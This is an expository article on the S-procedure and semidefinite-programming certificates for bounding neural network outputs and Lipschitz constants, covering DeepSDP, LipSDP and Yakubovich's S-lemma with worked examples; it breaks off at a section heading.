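# The S-procedure and its lossiness in neural network certificates

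## Background: certificates for neural networks and quadratic constraints

The S-procedure is a method for proving that one quadratic inequality follows from several others. Each inequality is written as a statement that some quadratic function is nonnegative. The method multiplies each known function by a nonnegative number, called a multiplier, and checks that the function in the wanted inequality is everywhere at least as large as the sum. Control engineers have used it since the 1940s to prove that systems with a nonlinear component stay stable. Since about 2018, researchers have also used it to prove properties of neural networks, for instance that no small change to a picture can change a classifier's answer.

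Suitable multipliers prove the fact, but the fact can be true even when no suitable multipliers exist. Control theorists call the S-procedure lossless in settings where this cannot happen; in all other settings it is lossy. The term is old in control theory, and *Kalman-Popov-Yakubovich lemma and the S-procedure* (Gusev and Likhtarnikov, 2006) gives a history of the "theorem of losslessness".

### Networks and the verification question

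A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adds a constant (the bias) to get the pre-activation z, and applies a fixed activation function to z to get its output y. The most important activation function here is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, y = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer usually has no activation function.

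*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three ReLU neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. The neurons return y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the network outputs y₁ + y₂ − y₃. For the input (−0.5, 0.25), the pre-activations are −0.75, 0.25 and −0.25, the neurons return 0, 0.25 and 0, and the output is 0.25. Since y₂ − y₃ always equals x₂, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs.

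Verifying a network means checking whether its output stays at or below a bound d for every allowed input. The allowed inputs usually form a box, which gives each coordinate a lower limit l and an upper limit u, or a ball, which contains all points within distance r of a centre. Bollig's network has a maximum of 1 on the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1, so the bound holds there for every d ≥ 1.

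A single output is enough for many purposes, such as checking a classifier that picks the class with the highest score. Let the output be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, and let the box contain all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most ε in each pixel. If the maximum output over the box is below 0 for every wrong class, the classifier labels every picture in the box correctly.

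### Exact answers and certificates

One can find the exact maximum of a ReLU network on a box by checking every pattern of neurons that are on (y = z) or off (y = 0). For a fixed pattern, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and linear programming finds its maximum there quickly. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Bollig's network has three neurons and so eight possible patterns, though its inputs produce only four (leaving ties aside) because the second and third neurons switch on for opposite signs of x₂. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, attribute the difficulty to finding the right pattern, since a computer given that pattern can confirm in polynomial time that some input breaks the bound.

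No clever algorithm is likely to get around this in general, because the problem is NP-hard: it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. (Strictly, finding an input that breaks the bound is the NP-hard task. Confirming that no such input exists is its mirror image, which complexity theorists call coNP-hard.) The simplest proof comes from Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. Two ReLUs together compute an absolute difference:

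max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

A graph with positive and negative edge weights wᵢⱼ defines a network with one input xᵢ per node, one hidden layer, and a single output equal to the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges. If the inputs are 1 on some set S of nodes and 0 elsewhere, the output is the total weight of the edges between S and the other nodes, which is the weight of a cut. Every other input is a nonnegative combination of such points, and of their counterparts with 0 and −1, on which the network behaves linearly. The output is therefore positive for some input exactly when some cut has positive weight, and deciding whether such a cut exists is NP-complete. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard when the inputs are restricted to any set that contains an open set, however small.

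Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, proved hardness even for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. These are worst-case results. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas point out in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming* that exact solvers do work on small networks with small input sets, but they do not expect those solvers to scale.

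The usual approach is to compute an upper bound on the maximum instead of the maximum itself. A method is sound if its bound is never below the true maximum. If a sound method returns a bound of at most d, the true maximum is also at most d, and the data that prove the bound form a certificate. A method is incomplete if its bound can be too high, since it may then fail to prove a true statement.

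A crude way to certify Bollig's network is to bound every neuron separately. On the box, x₁ − x₂ is at most 2, so y₁ ≤ 2. Likewise y₂ ≤ 1 and y₃ ≥ 0, so the output is at most 3. This proves the claim for d = 3 but not for d = 2, even though the true maximum is well below 2, so a failed certificate is not evidence that a network is unsafe. The bound is loose because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = −1 while y₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 1, and bounding each neuron separately ignores this conflict.

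### Quadratic functions and matrix inequalities

Quadratic constraints can relate several quantities at once. A quadratic function is a polynomial of degree at most two, such as x² − 2xy + 3x − 1. A quadratic constraint is an inequality g(v) ≥ 0 with g quadratic, such as 1 − x² − y² ≥ 0, which holds exactly on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. For a network, v lists the inputs and the neurons' outputs, and a constraint can be used only if it holds for every v that the network can produce from an allowed input.

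A symmetric matrix turns into a quadratic function when one multiplies it by a vector from both sides. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), for example, gives x² − 2xy + 2y². A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if the function it gives is never negative. This one is, because

x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y².

The matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) is not positive semidefinite, since its quadratic form is xy, which is −1 at (1, −1). A symmetric 2×2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when both diagonal entries and the determinant are nonnegative.

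We can also include linear and constant terms by adding an entry fixed at 1 to the vector. For example, with the vector (1, x), the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives 1 − 2x + x², or (1 − x)². A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its matrix for this extended vector is positive semidefinite, and it is then a sum of squares. We can therefore determine whether the function is nonnegative at every point by checking one matrix.

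A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires that a symmetric matrix be positive semidefinite when its entries depend linearly on some unknowns. For example, the matrix with rows (1, s) and (s, t) has unknowns s and t. By the two-row test, it is positive semidefinite exactly when t ≥ s², so the solutions are the points on and above a parabola. This region is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points, and so is the solution set of every LMI. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises or maximises a linear function subject to LMIs. One example is minimising t − 2s over the region above. Since t ≥ s², we have t − 2s ≥ s² − 2s = (s − 1)² − 1, so the minimum is −1, at s = t = 1. Standard software solves SDPs efficiently, at least up to moderate size, whereas solving a general system of quadratic inequalities can take exponential time.

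### The ReLU as three quadratic constraints

A ReLU has a kink at 0, so no single polynomial equals it. Three constraints nevertheless pin it down completely. The equation y = max(0, z) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(z − y) = 0.

The equation y(z − y) = 0 holds only if y = 0 or y = z. If y = 0, then y ≥ z gives z ≤ 0, so y = max(0, z). If y = z, then y ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0, so again y = max(0, z). Conversely, y = max(0, z) satisfies all three constraints. All three are needed. For example, z = 5, y = 0 would pass without y ≥ z, and z = y = −3 would pass without y ≥ 0. The equation is equivalent to the two inequalities y(z − y) ≥ 0 and −y(z − y) ≥ 0, so its multiplier may have either sign.

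The input set is easier to describe with quadratic constraints. The condition −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is equivalent to 1 − x² ≥ 0. More generally, when l ≤ u, the condition l ≤ x ≤ u is equivalent to (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, because the two factors can't both be negative. A box therefore needs one quadratic constraint per coordinate, while a ball with center c and radius r needs only one, r² − ‖x − c‖² ≥ 0, in any number of dimensions.

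Each pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs or of the previous layer's outputs, so substituting it for z leaves every constraint quadratic. Bollig's network on its box becomes eleven constraints on x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with three for each neuron and two for the box. Maximising y₁ + y₂ − y₃ under these constraints is exactly equivalent to the original problem, so for networks in general it is just as hard. For smooth activations such as tanh, the translation is weaker because a finite list of quadratic constraints can only confine points to a region around the curve.

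### From stability theory to neural networks

In the 1940s, Anatolii Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov, working in the Soviet Union, studied control systems that are linear except for one component, whose response curve the engineer knows only roughly. Suppose this component turns z into y, and the engineer knows only that its curve lies between the lines y = 0 and y = kz. In present-day notation, this is the quadratic constraint y(kz − y) ≥ 0. To prove stability, one looks for an energy-like quadratic function of the system's state that keeps decreasing. Its rate of decrease is quadratic in the state and y, and must be nonnegative only where the constraint holds. One therefore subtracts a nonnegative multiple of y(kz − y) from this rate and requires the remainder to be nonnegative everywhere. The ReLU is a special case with k = 1 and the inequality sharpened to an equation.

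*A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) traces the mathematics back to a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions that Paul Finsler proved in 1937, and reports that the method had no well-founded theory when Lur'e and Postnikov used it. Mark Aizerman and Felix Gantmacher named it the "S-method" in their book on stability, after an auxiliary matrix S (for stability), and the name later became "S-procedure". In 1971 Vladimir Yakubovich proved what is now called the S-lemma, which states that the procedure never fails when there is only one constraint and some point satisfies it strictly.

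Two groups applied quadratic constraints to neural networks within a few months of each other. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, started from optimisation. They wrote the ReLU as the three constraints above, replaced every product of two variables with a new unknown, and required the matrix of these unknowns to be positive semidefinite. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, started from robust control, the branch of engineering that deals with imperfectly known systems. They treated an activation function as Lur'e had treated his component, replacing it with quadratic constraints on its input and output and then applying the S-procedure. They credit Raghunathan and colleagues for the exact description of the ReLU. For the same list of constraints,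 each approach's semidefinite program is the dual of the other's.

### Adding constraints up

The smallest example of the method at work derives x ≤ 1 from the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0:

1 − x = ½(1 − x²) + ½(1 − x)².

The multiplier is ½ and the remainder is a square, so the right side is nonnegative wherever the constraint holds. In the S-procedure, we always look for an identity of this form, with d minus the output on the left and all the network's constraints on the right.

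With several constraints, suitable multipliers may not exist even when the implication is true. Pólik and Terlaky give the example u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0. These constraints imply u ≥ 1 and v ≥ 1, so uv ≥ 1, but no multipliers prove it. Suppose uv − 1 were equal to a(u² − 1) + b(v² − 1) + cu + ev plus a remainder that is never negative, with a, b, c and e all nonnegative. The remainder contains −au² and −bv², so a and b must be 0, because otherwise the remainder would decrease without bound along one of the axes. The remainder is then uv plus linear and constant terms, which decreases without bound along the line v = −u.

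The four constraints together imply that uv ≥ 1, but adding them up loses this information. A ReLU network supplies at least three constraints per neuron, so it falls well outside the case that Yakubovich settled. The central question about these certificates is therefore when taking a weighted sum of the constraints loses information, and how much.

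## How the S-procedure turns many constraints into one matrix inequality

One can find multipliers for a few constraints by hand, but a network with hundreds of neurons has more than a thousand constraints, so a computer has to find the multipliers. This is practical because the search is a semidefinite program regardless of the number of constraints.

### The general recipe

As before, v lists the inputs and the neurons' outputs. Let c(v) be the final output, which is a linear function of v, and let g₁(v) ≥ 0, …, gₘ(v) ≥ 0 be the network's quadratic constraints. To prove that c(v) ≤ d, one gives each constraint a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, adds up the weighted constraints and subtracts the sum from d − c(v). This leaves a remainder:

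r(v) = d − c(v) − λ₁g₁(v) − … − λₘgₘ(v).

The goal is to choose the multipliers so that r(v) ≥ 0 for every v, including vectors that violate the constraints. If such multipliers exist, the bound follows in three lines:

1. Let v be any vector that satisfies all the constraints.
2. By the definition of r, d − c(v) = λ₁g₁(v) + … + λₘgₘ(v) + r(v).
3. No term on the right is negative, so c(v) ≤ d.

The multiplier of an equation may again have either sign, since its term in the second line is zero.

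Any multipliers that make r nonnegative prove the bound, even if they came from a guess or a solver that stopped early. Leaving out a constraint is the same as setting its multiplier to 0, which can make the bound worse but never false. However, every constraint used in the proof must be true of the network. A single false constraint can produce a false certificate, and a published method described below contained such a constraint.

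It would be enough for r to be nonnegative wherever the constraints hold, but checking that is no easier than the original problem. Nonnegativity everywhere is a stronger requirement, which is why the method can fail to prove a true bound, but it takes only one matrix to check. Write each function as a symmetric matrix acting on the extended vector (1, v). The diagonal holds the constant and the coefficients of the squares, and every other coefficient splits evenly between two mirror-image entries. Let Gᵢ be the matrix of gᵢ and C the matrix of c, and let E have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The matrix of the remainder is then

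R = dE − C − λ₁G₁ − … − λₘGₘ,

and R has to be positive semidefinite.

E, C and the Gᵢ consist of known numbers, and the unknowns d and λᵢ only multiply them. The condition on R is therefore a linear matrix inequality, even though the constraints themselves are quadratic and may describe a very irregular set. As with every LMI, the solutions form a convex set, so a solver can't get stuck at a list of multipliers that is only locally the best. Minimising d subject to this inequality and to λᵢ ≥ 0 is a semidefinite program, and its optimal value is the certified bound. (In some cases no multipliers reach the optimal value exactly, but there are certificates for every larger d.)

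The size of R depends only on the length of v, so each extra constraint adds one unknown to the search without adding rows to R.

### One neuron in full

The smallest network has one input x between −1 and 1 and one neuron, y = max(0, x). Its maximum output is 1. It has four constraints, and their multipliers are τ for 1 − x² ≥ 0, η for y ≥ 0, ν for y − x ≥ 0 and λ for the equation xy − y² = 0. For the claim y ≤ d, the remainder is

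r = d − y − τ(1 − x²) − ηy − ν(y − x) − λ(xy − y²).

Collecting the coefficients gives the matrix R, shown here with its rows and columns labelled by the entries of the extended vector (1, x, y):

| | 1 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d − τ | ν/2 | −(1 + η + ν)/2 |
| x | ν/2 | τ | −λ/2 |
| y | −(1 + η + ν)/2 | −λ/2 | λ |

The multipliers for d = 1 can be found from the point x = y = 1, where the output reaches the bound. There d − y is 0, so every term on the right side of the certificate must also be 0. Since y is 1, η must be 0. The remainder must vanish too, and because R is positive semidefinite, this means R maps the vector (1, 1, 1) to zero, so each row of R sums to 0. The first row gives τ = ½, and the others give λ = 1 + ν.

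The simplest choice is ν = 0 and λ = 1. R then has the rows (½, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), and the certificate is

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ½(x − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

The sum of the two squares expands to ½ + ½x² + y² − xy − y. Adding ½ − ½x² and xy − y² leaves 1 − y.

One can also check the matrix by its eigenvalues, without finding the squares. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its smallest eigenvalue is nonnegative. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (Caverly and Forbes, 2026) includes this test. The eigenvalues here are 0, ½ and 3/2. One of them has to be zero because R sends (1, 1, 1) to zero, and on a computer a tiny rounding error could turn that zero negative and make the matrix fail the test. With the same multipliers and d = 1.01, all three eigenvalues are positive, which leaves some room for rounding.

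This certificate is not the only one. Every ν between 0 and 1 works, with λ = 1 + ν, and ν = 1 gives an identity with a single square:

1 − y = ½(1 − x²) + (y − x) + 2(xy − y²) + ½(1 + x − 2y)².

The first certificate needs both of its constraints, because 1 − x² ≥ 0 puts no limit on y, and xy − y² = 0 allows x = y = 100. Yakubovich's S-lemma covers only a single constraint, so it does not apply here. The S-procedure is still lossless in this example, since the certified bound equals the true maximum. This depends on the interval. For −4 ≤ x ≤ 1 the maximum is still 1, but the same kinds of constraints certify only y ≤ 25/24.

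Because λ is positive in both certificates, they need only the inequality xy − y² ≥ 0, which is half of the equation. The first certificate therefore holds for any activation function whose curve lies between the lines y = 0 and y = x, such as tanh.

In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) write the one-neuron problem as the same kind of 3×3 condition for any interval and any bias. With the multipliers ½ and 1, their matrix is twice the one above. They also prove that the resulting bound is exact under certain conditions.

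### Input, activation and output blocks

For a whole network, it helps to sort the constraints by what they describe, as Fazlyab and colleagues do in their semidefinite program, DeepSDP. They place the fixed 1 at the end of the extended vector rather than the beginning and require the matrix of −2r to be negative semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic function is never positive. This is the same as the condition on R, apart from the sign and the factor of 2.

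Suppose a network has one hidden layer with weights W₀ and biases b₀, and an output layer with weights W₁ and biases b₁. For an input x, the hidden neurons have pre-activations z = W₀x + b₀ and outputs y = φ(z), where φ applies the activation function to each entry. The network returns f(x) = W₁y + b₁. DeepSDP uses three matrices.

The matrix P describes the input set. It acts on (x, 1) and gives a function that is nonnegative for every allowed input. For a box, this function is a weighted sum of one constraint per coordinate,

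2γ₁(x₁ − l₁)(u₁ − x₁) + 2γ₂(x₂ − l₂)(u₂ − x₂) + …,

with multipliers γᵢ ≥ 0. For a ball or an ellipsoid, one multiplier is enough.

The matrix Q describes the activation functions. It acts on (z, y, 1), and each ReLU contributes

2λᵢyᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) + 2νᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) + 2ηᵢyᵢ,

where λᵢ may have either sign and νᵢ and ηᵢ are nonnegative. For a single neuron, Q has the rows (0, λ, −ν), (λ, −2λ, ν + η) and (−ν, ν + η, 0).

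The matrix S describes the claim as a quadratic function of (x, f(x), 1). If the claim is that a weighted sum of the outputs, cᵀf(x), is at most d, the function is 2(cᵀf(x) − d).

These matrices act on different vectors, so one can't add them yet. Both z and f(x) are linear functions of x and y, though, and substituting them turns all three matrices into matrices that act on (x, y, 1). Fazlyab and colleagues call the results M_in(P), M_mid(Q) and M_out(S). M_in(P) is P with rows and columns of zeros added for y. M_mid(Q) is Q after the substitution z = W₀x + b₀. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is 2x − 1, the term λy(z − y) becomes λy(2x − 1 − y). M_out(S) is S after the substitution f(x) = W₁y + b₁. The condition is that

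M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where "⪯ 0" means negative semidefinite. For an allowed input x and the outputs y that the network computes from it, the first two matrices give nonnegative numbers. All three numbers together are at most 0, so the third, 2(cᵀf(x) − d), is at most 0 as well. This is the three-line proof from above with the signs reversed.

For the one-neuron example with d = 1, the blocks look like this:

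| Block | Row for x | Row for y | Row for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_in(P), γ = ½ | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| M_mid(Q), λ = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| M_out(S), d = 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, −2) |
| Sum | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, −2, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |

The sum gives the function −(x − y)² − (1 − y)², which is −2 times the remainder found earlier. None of the three blocks is negative semidefinite by itself.

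The unknowns are the multipliers γᵢ, λᵢ, νᵢ and ηᵢ. If the goal is to find the best bound and not just check a given one, d is also unknown. The weights and biases are fixed, so every entry of the sum depends linearly on the unknowns.

Deeper networks need no new idea. Let v list the input and the outputs of all hidden layers. One matrix A, made of the weight matrices of the hidden layers placed side by side in a staircase, gives all the pre-activations at once as Av + b, where b lists all the biases. A second matrix B deletes the input from v and keeps the neurons' outputs. The equations of all the hidden layers then become a single equation,

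Bv = φ(Av + b),

which has the same form as that of one layer. M_mid(Q) comes from substituting Av + b for z and Bv for y, and the condition looks the same as before. The certificate therefore treats all layers together. It does not compute a bound for the first layer and pass it on to the second.

Rough bounds computed beforehand can give the solver more freedom. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's pre-activation is nonnegative for every allowed input, then y ≥ z becomes the equation y = z, and νᵢ may have either sign. If the pre-activation is always negative, y ≥ 0 becomes y = 0, and ηᵢ may have either sign. Fazlyab and colleagues computed such bounds in all their experiments.

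Some properties require several claims, such as the nine needed for a ten-class classifier, one for each wrong class. DeepSDP solves a separate matrix inequality for each claim, with its own multipliers. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) introduced a semidefinite program that covers all wrong classes at once.

S can also describe a curved region. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, used this for random inputs of which one knows only the mean and the covariance matrix. By Chebyshev's inequality, an input with n coordinates falls with probability at least p inside the ellipsoid

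(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. They take this ellipsoid as the input set and use the three blocks to find an ellipsoid that contains all the corresponding outputs. The network's output then also falls inside that second ellipsoid with probability at least p.

### How large the problem gets

The constraints so far are neuron-wise, meaning that each involves the input and output of a single neuron. There are also coupling constraints, which involve several neurons and can tighten the bound. Any line through two points of the ReLU's curve has a slope between 0 and 1. When the network processes an input, neurons i and j supply two such points, (zᵢ, yᵢ) and (zⱼ, yⱼ), and so

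(yᵢ − yⱼ)((zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This holds for every pair of neurons with the same activation function, even if they are in different layers.

For a network with n₀ inputs and n hidden neurons, the matrix has n₀ + n + 1 rows. A box constraint on the input needs n₀ multipliers, and the ReLUs need 3n. Coupling every pair of hidden neurons adds another n(n − 1)/2.

| Network | Rows | Multipliers without coupling | Extra multipliers for all pairs |
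|---|---|---|---|
| One input, one neuron | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Bollig's network | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 784 inputs (a 28×28 picture), 500 neurons | 1,285 | 2,284 | 124,750 |

Without coupling, the number of multipliers grows in proportion to the size of the network, but the semidefinite program is still slow to solve for large networks because its matrix has about one row for each input and neuron. When Fazlyab and colleagues tested random networks with ten inputs on a personal computer, the average solving time rose from 0.82 seconds with one hidden layer to about 165 seconds with five. With all pairs coupled, the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of neurons, and they considered coupling all pairs infeasible even for medium-sized networks.

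### Bounding a Lipschitz constant

The same recipe can limit how fast a network's output changes. The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Suppose that f is the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one, and that it equals m > 0 for some picture. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L, no change to the picture of length less than m/L can put the wrong class ahead. One such bound works for every picture, whereas a DeepSDP certificate covers only the input set for which someone computed it.

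Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained the bound by writing quadratic constraints for differences. Their method is called LipSDP. Feed two inputs to a network with one hidden layer, and let Δx, Δz, Δy and Δf be the differences between the two inputs, pre-activations, hidden outputs and final outputs. The biases cancel, which leaves Δz = W₀Δx and Δf = W₁Δy. For each neuron, the ReLU's slope gives

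Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0.

This is also true of tanh and of every other activation function with slopes between 0 and 1.

The claim ‖Δf‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖ becomes quadratic when one squares both sides. With ρ = L², it says that ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δy‖² ≥ 0. Now give the neurons' constraints the multipliers 2tᵢ, with tᵢ ≥ 0, and subtract their sum from the left side. As in DeepSDP, LipSDP requires the negative of the remainder to have a negative semidefinite matrix. Let T be the diagonal matrix with the entries tᵢ, and let I be the identity matrix. The matrix is then

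| | Δx | Δy |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | −ρI | W₀ᵀT |
| Δy | TW₀ | −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ |

If the matrix is negative semidefinite, √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The matrix has no row for the constant 1, because every term is a product of two differences. The unknowns are ρ and one multiplier per neuron, and minimising ρ gives the best bound. If the slopes lie between α and β instead of 0 and 1, the top left block becomes −ρI − 2αβW₀ᵀTW₀, and the two off-diagonal blocks are multiplied by α + β.

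The absolute value is a good example. Two ReLUs compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the Lipschitz constant is 1. With t₁ = t₂ = 1 and ρ = 1, the certificate is

Δx² − (Δy₁ + Δy₂)² = 2Δy₁(Δx − Δy₁) + 2Δy₂(−Δx − Δy₂) + (Δx − Δy₁ + Δy₂)².

The LipSDP bound is therefore exact. The usual quick bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices (the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector). Both norms are √2 here, so this bound is 2. It allows for both neurons responding fully at once with their effects adding up, even though their inputs always change in opposite directions.

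LipSDP never does worse than the product of the norms. To see this, let every tᵢ equal ‖W₁‖² and set ρ = ‖W₀‖²‖W₁‖². Since ‖W₀Δx‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖‖Δx‖ and ‖W₁Δy‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖‖Δy‖, the remainder is at least

‖W₁‖²‖W₀Δx − Δy‖²,

which is nonnegative. The inequality therefore always has a solution, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also points out.

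For deeper networks, one stacks the layers as in DeepSDP. Each constraint links a layer only to the one before it, so the nonzero blocks of the matrix lie on the diagonal and directly beside it. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes how the ECLipsE method uses this structure to split the large inequality into one step per layer. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, skip the semidefinite program and compute the multipliers from explicit formulas. Their bounds are still valid because any multipliers that satisfy the inequality form a certificate. They also show that, at any depth, the product of the norms corresponds to a particular choice of multipliers.

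The search is convex only because the network is fixed. When the weights are trained to meet a Lipschitz bound, they become unknowns too, and the matrix contains products of weights and multipliers, such as TW₀. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) avoids these products by fixing T beforehand and rewriting the inequality to be linear in the weights and ρ. This makes the bound looser, since a fixed T is generally not the best one for the final network.

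Pauli and colleagues also found the false constraint mentioned earlier. The original version of LipSDP included multipliers for pairs of neurons, which assumed that

(Δy₁ − Δy₂)((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)) ≥ 0.

This constraint resembles DeepSDP's coupling constraint, but DeepSDP's compares two points on the activation curve, while this one involves four because each of the two neurons now has two pre-activations. For ReLUs, if the first neuron's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1, then Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 0.5 and Δy₁ − Δy₂ = 0 − 1 = −1, so the left side is −1 × 1.5 = −1.5.

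Pauli and colleagues built a network that demonstrates this error. It has one input and two tanh neurons, and it closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both neurons have the same input weight, so Δz₁ = Δz₂, and the false constraint then forces Δy₁ = Δy₂. The output depends only on y₁ − y₂, so the network would have to be constant. The original inequality therefore has a solution for every ρ > 0 and wrongly certifies a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to 0. Restricting T to diagonal matrices, as in the inequality above, removes the false constraints and makes the theorem correct.

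## Why a single quadratic constraint loses nothing

With a single constraint, it costs nothing to require that the remainder be nonnegative everywhere. Yakubovich's S-lemma states this precisely.

Let f and g be quadratic functions of x, and suppose that g(x₀) > 0 for at least one point x₀. Then f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with g(x) ≥ 0 if and only if there is a multiplier λ ≥ 0 such that

f(x) − λg(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

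In a certificate, f is d minus the output. The three-line proof in the previous section covers the "if" part, so the only difficulty is showing that a multiplier exists. The condition g(x₀) > 0 is called the Slater condition. A ball of positive radius satisfies it with x₀ at the centre.

For convex problems this would be nothing new. Farkas's theorem gives multipliers for any number of constraints if f is convex, every constraint function is concave and some point satisfies all the constraints strictly. The S-lemma assumes nothing of the kind. For example, x² − 1 ≥ 0 allows two separate pieces of the line, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. The function 2x² + x − 1 is nonnegative on both pieces but negative between −1 and ½, and a multiplier still exists:

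2x² + x − 1 = (3/2)(x² − 1) + ½(x + 1)².

The lemma requires both functions to be quadratic. For example, the constraint x³ ≥ 0 implies x ≥ 0, but for every λ ≥ 0, x − λx³ is negative at negative x close to zero.

The lemma also guarantees that if no multiplier exists, some point satisfies the constraint and violates the claim. With several constraints, a failed search for multipliers does not show that the claim is false. Hauser (2013) points out in *The S-Procedure via Dual Cone Calculus* that a single matrix inequality can replace the infinitely many inequalities, one for each point, needed to state that f is nonnegative on a region. The matrix inequality stays linear even if the coefficients of f are unknown.

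### Dines's theorem

Yakubovich's proof restates the question in terms of a set of points in the plane. Suppose for now that f and g are quadratic forms, meaning that all their terms have degree two. Each x gives a point (g(x), f(x)), and the set of all these points is the joint range of the two forms. Lloyd Dines proved in 1941 that this set is always convex.

Pólik and Terlaky give a short proof. Let P and Q be the points of the joint range given by the vectors p and q, and let R be a point on the segment between them. We need a vector that the two forms map to R. Multiplying a vector by s multiplies both forms by s², so the joint range contains the whole ray from the origin through each of its points. If P, Q and the origin lie on one line, R is on one of these rays, so such a vector exists.

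Otherwise, some linear function T on the plane equals 1 at both P and Q, and therefore also at R. Now move from p to q along the vectors p cos θ + q sin θ, with θ going from 0° to 90°. The corresponding point in the plane moves continuously from P to Q, and the value of T along the way is

cos² θ + sin² θ + 2γ sin θ cos θ = 1 + γ sin 2θ

for some constant γ. If γ ≥ 0, this is always positive. If γ < 0, let θ go from 0° to −90° instead, which keeps T positive and leads to −q, whose point is also Q. Either way, the moving point travels from P to Q inside the half-plane T > 0, so it has to cross the ray from the origin through R. Rescaling the vector at the crossing gives R itself.

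This argument works only in the plane, because in three dimensions a curve can pass a ray without touching it. A claim and two constraints give three quadratic forms, whose joint range need not be convex. *Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) uses the forms x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₃x₁ as an example. Their product is (x₁x₂x₃)², so they are never all negative at once. But the vectors (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) give the points (−1, 0, 0), (0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), whose average is negative in every coordinate, so the joint range is not convex.

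### The multiplier as the slope of a line

Suppose that f(x) ≥ 0 whenever g(x) ≥ 0. Then the joint range shares no points with the lower right quadrant of the plane, where g ≥ 0 and f < 0. Because both sets are convex and they are disjoint, a line separates them. The line passes through the origin, because the origin belongs to the joint range and the quadrant comes arbitrarily close to it.

A line through the origin with the whole lower right quadrant on one side can't slope downwards to the right, so it is either the vertical axis or a line f = λg with λ ≥ 0. If it were the vertical axis, the joint range would lie in the left half of the plane, and g would never be positive. But g(x₀) > 0, so the line is f = λg, and the joint range lies on or above it. Hence f(x) − λg(x) ≥ 0 for every x, where the multiplier λ is the slope of the line.

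*A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* (De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty, 2021) gives the same argument for any number of constraints and for functions that need not be quadratic. The separation still works whenever the set in question is convex, so a single quadratic constraint is special because Dines's theorem guarantees that convexity.

### Linear and constant terms

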